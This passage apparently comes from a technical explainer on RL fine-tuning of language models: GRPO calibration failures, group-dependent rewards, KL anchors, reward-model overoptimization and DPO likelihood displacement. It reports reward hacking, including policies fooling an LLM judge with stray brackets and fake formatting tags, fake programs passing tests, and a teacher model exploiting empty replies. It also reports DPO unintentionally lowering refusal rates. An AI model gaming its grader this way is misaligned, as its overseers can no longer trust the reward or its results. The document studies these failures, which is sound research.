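These false odds become more extreme as the forecasts move towards them. If the forecasts cluster around 70%, a small change δ in the forecast changes ln x by about δ/0.7 and ln(1 − x) by about δ/0.3. So σ₀ is about 7/3 times σ₁, and the true odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, or 84%. Once the forecasts cluster around 84%, the odds become 343 to 27, or 93%, and after that 97%. This continues until the forecasts reach the highest probability the model can state. For events with a true probability below 50%, the same process drives forecasts towards zero.

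Changing the reward does not solve this. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern with the Brier score and suspected that it holds for proper scoring rules in general. A short argument supports their suspicion for forecasts that cluster tightly. When the true probability is 70%, honest reporting is optimal only if a small change in the forecast changes the reward 7/3 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, since the two effects must cancel at odds of 7 to 3. Any smooth proper scoring rule therefore gives the same ratio of standard deviations and the same false odds.

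### What happened in training

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 synthetic yes/no questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own known rate of "yes". They trained a minimal model to choose a probability from 1% to 99%. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model, on results from CRISPR screens, experiments in which biologists suppress individual genes and measure the effect on cells. The model had to state the probability that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity.

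| | ECE: synthetic | ECE: CRISPR | Accuracy: synthetic | Accuracy: CRISPR | AUROC: synthetic | AUROC: CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Accuracy doesn't reveal the damage because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%. If an event has a 60% chance, forecasts of 60% and 99% both count as predicting that it will happen, and both are right 60% of the time. In the synthetic experiment, GRPO pushed the forecast for every category to 1% or 99%, always on the correct side of 50%. The likelier outcome occurred 75.1% of the time, but the model's confidence in it was always 99%, so the calibration error was 0.99 − 0.751 = 0.239. AUROC, the chance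 that a random "yes" case has a higher forecast than a random "no" case, shows part of the damage, because a model that forecasts 99% for everything above 50% can't rank a 95% event above a 60% one.

The CRISPR figure for GRPO is probably worse than a careful developer would get. Bereket and Leskovec used the same late checkpoint for every version of GRPO, although standard GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. Stopping then would have limited the overconfidence, but only a developer tracking the reward rather than accuracy would have known to stop.

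Forecasts of real events show a similar pattern. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with a reward based on the Brier score. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. These shares don't measure calibration directly, because extreme forecasts are sometimes right, but it is hard to justify giving an unlikely but possible event a probability of exactly zero.

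### When the division flattens or shifts a forecast

Overconfidence isn't the only possible result. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. In a large group, the division replaces each true probability with that probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the total is one. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) An invented example with three outcomes shows what can happen:

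| Standard deviations for A, B and C | Target for A | Target for B | Target for C | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 50% | 30% | 20% | None |
| 1, 2, 2 | 67% | 20% | 13% | Sharper |
| 1.5, 1, 1 | 40% | 36% | 24% | Flatter |
| 2, 1, 1 | 33% | 40% | 27% | B overtakes A |

The forecast becomes sharper when the likelier outcomes have the smaller standard deviations. It can become flatter when the model underrates a likely outcome. In the two-outcome case, if the truth is 70% but the forecasts cluster around 30%, the false odds are 7 × 3 to 3 × 7, which makes the target 50%. This flattening is temporary, because the target rises as the forecasts rise and then overshoots 70%.

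Ye and colleagues tested the division with GLM-4.5-Air, a model that searched a news archive before forecasting. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.731. Training with a log-likelihood reward worsened the score to 0.779 with the division and improved it to 0.687 without it. With the Brier score as the reward, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, although about half of that gap came from answers in an invalid format. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either comparison. The division made the forecasts too sharp in both, so flattening and shifting remain theoretical possibilities.

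The same problem may affect models trained to state confidence in their answers. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this training typically uses GRPO with the division. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the division scales both by the same standard deviation, so it doesn't favor either. But when a model gives the same answer every time, the answers are all right or all wrong, as with a forecast. The division then shrinks the penalty for high confidence in the all-wrong groups. If the model can't tell those questions from the ones it always gets right, it should become overconfident on both.

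The simplest fix is to leave out the division, as the versions of RLOO and PPO that Bereket and Leskovec tested already do. On right-or-wrong tasks, this may slow learning, which Ge and colleagues found was faster with the division. After removing the division, Turtel and colleagues saw gibberish and switches between English and Chinese, and added filters that penalized both. In contrast, when Ye and colleagues used the Brier reward, 121 of 3,188 forecasts were invalid with the division and 3 without it. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In Ge and colleagues' math experiments, this did worse than dividing by each group's own standard deviation, but it should largely avoid the forecasting problem because both outcomes share the same divisor.

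### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Gao and colleagues show that subtracting the group mean changes the goal when an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group, so removing the division does not help. Developers use such rewards to keep a model's answers varied, to cover several valid solutions, or to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population.

An answer can affect the group's total reward in two ways, through its own reward and through the rewards of the other answers. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected update follows

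own expected reward + α × expected total reward of the others.

Training maximizes the group's total reward only if α is 1. With no baseline, α is 0, so training ignores an answer's effect on the others' rewards. With GRPO or RLOO, α is −1/(G − 1), which is −1 for two answers, −1/3 for four and −1/7 for eight. Because α is negative, training reinforces an answer for lowering the others' rewards. In effect, an answer's payoff is its own reward minus the average of the others' rewards. The payoffs in a group always add up to zero, which is why Gao and colleagues call the result a tournament.

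Ordinary rewards, such as a match with a reference solution, escape this problem because no answer can change what the others earn.

Suppose a group has two answers, each with a quality of 0.8, and the reward is quality × (1 + 2 × distance), where the distance is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. In both cases each reward equals the group's mean, so both advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the bonus even though it triples the reward.

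If the qualities are 0.9 and 0.7, the better answer gets an advantage of 0.1 when the distance is 0 and 0.3 when it is 1. The diversity bonus therefore only strengthens the push towards the better answer, and a larger bonus makes the model less diverse. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by training Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended prompts with two answers each. Out of ten samples, the untrained model gave 4.33 distinct answers on average, and the GRPO-trained model gave 2.65. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the trained model gave 23 in seven of ten samples.

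Rewarding every answer in a group when at least one is correct fails for the same reason. All the answers get the same reward, so all the advantages are zero.

### Matching the spread of human opinion

Gao and colleagues also tested the theorem on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, and its answers were meant to vary as much as real people's do. The reward for each answer was twice the share of people who gave it, minus the fraction of the model's other samples that matched it.

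Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, and the model gives two samples. If both are A, each earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. If both are B, each earns 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. In both cases the two rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero. If the samples differ, A earns 1.2 and B earns 0.8, for advantages of +0.2 and −0.2. Only differing samples update the model, and those updates favor A, so the model ends up always answering A.

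To maximize the total reward, the trainer would credit each sample with the sum for the pair: 0.4 for two As, −0.4 for two Bs and 2.0 for one of each. If the model says A with probability a, choosing A leads to an expected total of 2 − 1.6a, and choosing B to 2.4a − 0.4. These are equal at a = 0.6, which is the true share. This is the idea behind Team-GRPO, the method that Gao and colleagues propose. For groups of three or more, the credit for an answer is

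total reward of the group − G/(G − 1) × total reward of the group without that answer.

The next table gives the share of A that each method would reach in this example and its measured error on GlobalOpinionQA after 200 training steps. The error is the sum of squared differences between the model's distribution of answers and the human one, on 510 questions not in the training data.

| Method | Samples per question | Share of A in the example | Error on GlobalOpinionQA |
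|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.197 |
| GRPO | 2 | 100% | 0.491 |
| GRPO | 4 | 80% | 0.181 |
| GRPO | 8 | 73% | 0.179 |
| No group baseline | 2 | 70% | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 60% | 0.081 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 60% | 0.077 |

With groups of two samples, GRPO made the model far worse than it was before training. On 97% of test items, at least 90% of its samples gave the same answer, so it presented divided populations as nearly unanimous. These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, and adding that step changed the error only slightly, to 0.508. Larger groups helped only up to a point, because GRPO approaches the no-baseline result as groups grow, and that result is still too concentrated. Gao and colleagues predicted the collapse before running the experiment, so it supports the theorem more strongly than the error scores alone would. Team-GRPO's training target is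 the human distribution itself, so its remaining error probably reflects how hard it is to guess opinions on unfamiliar questions.

### Fixes and their costs

Team-GRPO needs almost no extra computation when the reward comes from comparing pairs of answers, because the trainer can reuse comparisons it has already made. If a judge has to score the group as a whole, the trainer must call the judge one more time for each answer in the group. For groups of four or more, Team-GRPO's updates have 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of RLOO's. Its more varied model also gives a slightly worse typical answer than GRPO's. In the open-ended test, the average quality of the first sample was 7.58 before training, 8.51 after Team-GRPO and 9.04 after GRPO.

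A simpler remedy is to keep GRPO and increase the diversity bonus. If the bonus is the same for both answers in a pair and is added to the quality score, multiplying it by 2(G − 1)/(G − 2), where G is the group size, exactly restores the intended goal. The factor is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight, but no factor works for groups of two. If the bonus multiplies quality instead, as in the 0.9 and 0.7 example, adjusting it generally can't restore the goal at any group size. In calculations with graded quality scores, the best setting recovered 11% of the achievable reward with two answers, 89% with four and 96% with eight.

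Some developers want answers to compete with each other. When each answer's reward is its win rate against the rest of its group, the rewards add up to the same total whatever the answers are, so there is no group goal for the competition to distort. GRPO then only strengthens the competition, by a factor of G/(G − 1).

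## KL anchors: rewarding change while staying near a reference model

A KL anchor deliberately changes the goal of training by adding a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. Developers use it because rewards contain errors, and a model that stays close to its starting point is less able to exploit them.

### The objective and its optimum

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability under the trained policy. The trainer maximizes

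Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, in units called nats, and β sets the strength of the anchor. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by treating each probability as a variable, with a multiplier λ to make them add up to one. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

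r(y) − β [ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, show how Direct Preference Optimization, a method in the next section, builds on this formula.

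Z cancels when the formula compares two answers. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the resulting ratio to explain reward hacking:

π*(A) ÷ π*(B) = [π₀(A) ÷ π₀(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β).

The anchor measures only distance from the reference model, so whether an answer is true affects this ratio only through the reward and what the reference model has already learned.

### A reference model that is wrong 90% of the time

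Suppose the reference model gives the right answer 10% of the time, and the right answer earns 1 more in reward than a wrong one. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e, or about 2.72. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2.72:9, so the optimal policy is right only 23% of the time, even though the reward is perfectly accurate. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the policy is nearly always right.

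Now reverse the sign of the reward gap, so that a faulty reward gives the wrong answer 1 more than the right one.

| Anchor strength | Right, if the reward favors the right answer | Right, if the reward favors the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 23% | 3.9% |
| β = 0.46 | 50% | 1.2% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.0005% |

A strong anchor limits both the harm from a bad reward and the benefit from a good one, because the KL penalty depends only on how far the model moves from the reference model, not on whether the reward is good.

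The KL penalty also depends on the direction in which the policy moves. If a reference model is right 10% of the time, a policy that is always wrong has a KL divergence from it of ln(1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.11 nats. A policy that is always right has a divergence of ln(1 ÷ 0.1) = 2.30 nats, about 22 times as much. If the reference model were right 90% of the time, the two values would be swapped. An anchor therefore protects best against reward errors on questions where the reference model is already mostly right.

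### What the anchor preserves

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential term is 1, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. Suppose a verifier accepts both a correct program and a fake one that passes the tests by exploiting a gap in them. The reference model writes the correct program 3% of the time, the fake 1% of the time, and a rejected program otherwise. At β = 0.1, with a reward of 1 for acceptance, the optimal policy writes the correct program 75% of the time and the fake 25% of the time, still 3 to 1. Without the anchor, every mixture of the two is optimal, including one with only fakes.

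The same property preserves variety among correct answers. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training for reasoning, reports that a KL penalty kept a model's answers varied more reliably than the other measures tested, such as adjusting the sampling temperature.

Keeping the odds at 3 to 1 does not reduce the fakes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method that relies on the verifier alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. They compare two worlds with the same verifier. In the first, program A is correct and program B is a fake, and in the second the roles are swapped. Every reward, probability and gradient in the training record is identical in both worlds, so the trainer makes the same update in both. If that update makes the fake rarer in the first world, it makes the correct program rarer in the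 second. The result also applies to a KL penalty, which uses only the policy and the verifier. To guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers, the trainer needs new information about correctness. Moya and colleagues audited some of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the update. In their language-model experiment, ordinary training raised the verifier's reward while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this.

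Although the proof rules out a guarantee, the anchor can still help to the extent that the reference model captures information the verifier misses, which reference models often do in practice.

### Over-optimization of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labeled by the large one, and optimized policies against the proxies.

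The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

- picking the best of n samples: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better results. The formulas imply that with best-of-n, the whole gain is lost by the time the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, this happens at e², or about 7.4, times the peak value.

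An explicit KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. At any given distance from the initial model, policies trained with a penalty had the same gold reward as policies trained without one, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and some of the later experiments described below found larger benefits.

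How far is it safe to go? According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of the KL budget and ln M),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. They proved this for an idealized model and then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation. It implies that extra preference data buys little extra freedom to move. Doubling the comparisons adds at most about 0.7 nats to the useful budget, and multiplying them by a thousand adds at most about 7.

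### Resetting the anchor

Some developers replace the reference model with the latest policy at regular intervals. If each round of training reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same, the second round multiplies the first round's probabilities by exp(r ÷ β) again. After K rounds,

π_K(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(K × r(y) ÷ β).

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this is the same optimum as a single round with an anchor of strength β ÷ K. The restraint weakens in proportion to the number of rounds. In the example with the 90% wrong reference model and β = 1:

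| Rounds | Right, if the reward favors the right answer | Right, if the reward favors the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 69% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 94% | 0.07% |

When the reward favors the right answer, the policy ends the fifth round 0.04 nats from its latest reference model but 1.96 nats from the original. A developer who watches only the current penalty would not notice this drift.

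Resetting the reference model is useful when a fixed anchor limits how much the model can improve on a good reward. In the math training of *FABSVer* (2026), the KL divergence from a fixed reference model stopped growing late in training, and the reward grew more slowly too. Resetting the reference model at steps 273, 546 and 819 brought the divergence back to about zero each time, and the final reward was higher with resets at all three model sizes. *Scaling Up RL* also uses resets, because the KL penalty otherwise comes to dominate the updates.

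Resets can also do better than the formula predicts. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. A one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed anchor and 78.1% with resets. A weaker fixed anchor still did worse than resets, despite a similar proxy score. They attribute the gain to the policy settling, during long training within each round, in regions where small changes barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. But in a test on general instructions, resets and a fixed anchor performed about equally for the two smaller models, and the fixed anchor did better for the largest, 52.8% to 49.2%.

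Moving the anchor to the latest policy is dangerous when the reward is poor. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting new comparisons, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Starting each round from the original model was the most robust choice. When each round continued from the latest policy and used it as the new anchor, divergence from the original model accumulated. The policy over-optimized in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth.

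These results are compatible, given how the training setups differed. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak penalty (β = 0.0001) and comparisons on only 1,000 prompts per round, while Ackermann and colleagues used penalties of 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and a reward model trained on about 278,000 comparisons. Resetting multiplies the effect of the reward, including its errors. Fresh comparisons help, since the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round when training restarted from the original model, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

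### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no anchor, however strong, can keep a reward model safe if its errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

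One analysis models the reward as true utility plus an error. If the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility is light-tailed, that policy's utility is close to the reference model's. The policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an answer whose reward is enormously inflated by error.

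In a hypothetical case, a fraction 10 ÷ t of a policy's answers receive rewards that are too high by at least t, which raises the average reward by about 10 or more. The KL penalty depends on how rare such answers were in the reference model.

| Error t | How often the policy uses it | KL cost if the original chance was 1 ÷ t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it was e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
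| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same reward at a KL divergence near zero by selecting rarer and larger errors, but with the light tail the divergence never falls much below 10 nats.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the optimal policy's utility grow without bound. Without independence, this can fail. Suppose the reward model is accurate for very good and very bad answers but makes large errors on middling ones. Selecting for ever higher rewards then selects middling answers that the reward model overrates, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

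Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Using it for 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02, which is far from the catastrophic case.

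These measurements cover rewards, not errors, and searching so many possible texts can't rule out a rare extreme. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist within the budget, not that training would find them. Using a bounded reward, such as 0 or 1 from a verifier, prevents the catastrophic case but can still lead to ordinary reward hacking. Another option is to change the distance measure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a relative of KL, rules out unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

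Light tails do not explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw gold rewards fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and utility are not independent in real reward models, and that the answers with the most inflated scores tend to be bad.

### Anchors to a model that imitates people

The usual reference model imitates human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to such a model fails to keep behavior close to human behavior in new situations, because a careful imitator can't rule out behavior it has had no chance to observe.

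The proof assumes an ideal imitator that weighs every program that could have produced the human data, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. For every program that mimics people, there is another that does the same until some unprecedented event and then maximizes the reward. Suppose the extra instructions take 30 bits. Because the event has not happened yet, both programs fit the data equally well, and the second keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ of the first one's weight. A policy that switches to maximizing reward after the event therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, over its whole lifetime. More human data barely helps, because it makes the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe only extremely slowly.

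No real language model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight model trained to predict text. The trained policy played a teacher, the original Mixtral played a student, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, which led the student to give empty replies. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably.

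A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make near-certain something that the reference model would do once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the policy probably diverged more from real people than from the reference model that imitates them. Nearly all the KL divergence came at the start, when the policy switched to silence, and staying silent added little. They therefore advise developers to track the total KL divergence over a whole conversation, not the average per token. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the one with a 20-nat budget 89% of the time.

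"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proposes a different anchor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the human would give it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the anchor asks a person for help. In theory, staying close to this anchor guarantees staying at least as close to the human, but nobody knows how to compute it for a real language model.

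### When developers keep the penalty

The case for a penalty is strongest when the grader is easy to fool. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small models on grade-school math, once with a rule that checked the final answer and once with a weak language model as judge. The judge had access to the correct answer but could still be distracted. The table shows true accuracy after training.

| | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
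|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the judge and no KL penalty, the larger model ended far worse than it began. In runs with the smaller model, the policy had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty prevented most of the larger model's collapse. With the rule, the same penalty didn't help and lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points, although Ackermann and colleagues did not tune its strength for these tasks.

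*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found a similar benefit from a KL penalty with an ordinary reward model. A policy trained with PPO had a win rate of 40.2% with the penalty and 7.2% without it. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 9 nats with the penalty and 193 nats without it.

Developers differ on whether to keep the KL penalty in reasoning training. The GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards so that the model could move further from its starting point, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *Scaling Up RL* kept it but reset the reference model during training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty reward can do but doesn't fix the reward.

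Results from two other methods suggest that addressing the reward's errors more directly can work better than a KL penalty. Gradient regularization, the last row of the table, penalizes steep slopes in the objective instead of distance from the reference model, on the theory that reward models are least reliable at sharp peaks. It beat the KL penalty in all four columns. The pessimistic reward model in the other paper gives low scores where it might be wrong, and policies trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one.

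## Preference comparisons: learning which of two answers is better

When developers can't write a verifier, they usually collect comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model or to train the policy directly. The comparisons don't include absolute scores, so developers need another source for any information they leave out, such as whether either answer was good enough.

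### What the Bradley–Terry model cannot recover

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

A lead of 1 means A wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. To fit a reward model, the trainer adjusts the rewards until the predicted percentages match the observed choices. Because the formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, the trainer could add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing any prediction.

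Suppose annotators compare two answers to each of two questions. The last three columns give three sets of rewards that fit their choices.

| Question | Answer | Wins | Fit 1 | Fit 2 | Fit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Second World War end? | 1945 (true) | 88% | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| | 1944 (false) | 12% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| When did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1988 (false) | 88% | +1 | −1 | +3 |
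| | 1979 (false) | 12% | −1 | −3 | +1 |

All three fits match the data equally well. In Fit 2, only the true answer has a positive reward, while in Fit 3, 1988 has a higher reward than 1945. Asking more annotators about the same pairs would not help to choose between the fits.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that rewards differing only by a prompt-specific constant also lead to the same optimal policy under a KL anchor. The missing constant is therefore harmless when training only has to choose among answers to one question. If the data also compared 1988 with the true date, 1989, and the annotators knew which was correct, 1989 would get the highest reward.

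The constant matters when a developer uses the score across prompts, for instance to discard training examples below a cutoff or to make a model decline to answer when its best answer is poor. Some earlier projects set the average reward for each prompt to zero. This gives Fit 1, in which the better of two false dates scores as high as a correct one. Adding "I don't know" to the comparisons would provide a useful reference point, but only if the annotators could tell that 1988 was wrong.

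### From comparisons to a policy

The original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model first and then trains the policy against it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does both in one step. It starts from the best policy under a KL anchor, π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

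r(y) = β ln(π*(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + β ln Z.

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, but Z cancels in the difference between two rewards, like any other prompt-specific constant. With A as the preferred answer, B as the rejected one, and the policy in training, π, in place of π*, the difference in rewards is the *margin*

m = β ln(π(A) ÷ π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B) ÷ π₀(B)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the annotator's choice is σ(m), so DPO minimizes the average of −ln σ(m) over the dataset. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO.

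The DPO loss depends only on the margin. In the next table, β is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.693 |
| Policy X | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.626 |
| Policy Y | 4% | 1% | 95% | 0.626 |

Both policies make the preferred answer four times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. But Policy Y cuts the preferred answer to a fifth of its original probability and raises the total probability of answers nobody has compared from 60% to 95%. If each pair has one recorded winner, a larger margin also always lowers the loss, so the loss has no natural stopping point.

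Comparing all possible answers would rule out policy Y, because it would fix the odds between every two answers, and the probabilities must add up to one. But preference datasets usually contain only two answers per prompt. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that with such data, the DPO loss is equally consistent with a much weaker anchor, which penalizes drift only on the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy under this weaker anchor cuts the probability of every compared answer, including the preferred one, to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original value.

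### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. It can happen because models compute all their logits from shared parameters, so pushing down the rejected answer can also push down a preferred answer that resembles it. If every answer had a separate logit, each DPO step would raise the preferred answer's logit, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred answer's probability could not fall.

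Their analysis of one-word answers shows how. A language model summarizes the prompt as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each word has a list of the same length. The word's logit is the product of the two lists, entry by entry, added up. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of No minus Never. In an invented case with two entries per word, the first for how affirmative the word is and the second for how common it is as a reply, that direction is (−2, 1) − (−3, 0) = (1, 1). One step of that size has these effects:

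| Word | Entries | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 13.5% |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 86.4% |

As the annotator wanted, "No" is now about 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But "Never" is more strongly negative than "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

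Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the average probability of the preferred word before training and at its lowest point.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | Lowest | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% | 1% | Yes |
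| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% | 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% | 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% | 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is harmless, since a lowercase "yes" means the same thing. Razin and colleagues call the others catastrophic displacement, where probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning.

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers per unsafe prompt, then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs, preferring refusals to compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. An absolute reward for refusing would have given both refusals the same score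 and would not have made either one less likely.

Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike, as measured by the models' hidden states, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer's probability also raised them, but by less. Razin and colleagues note that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well.

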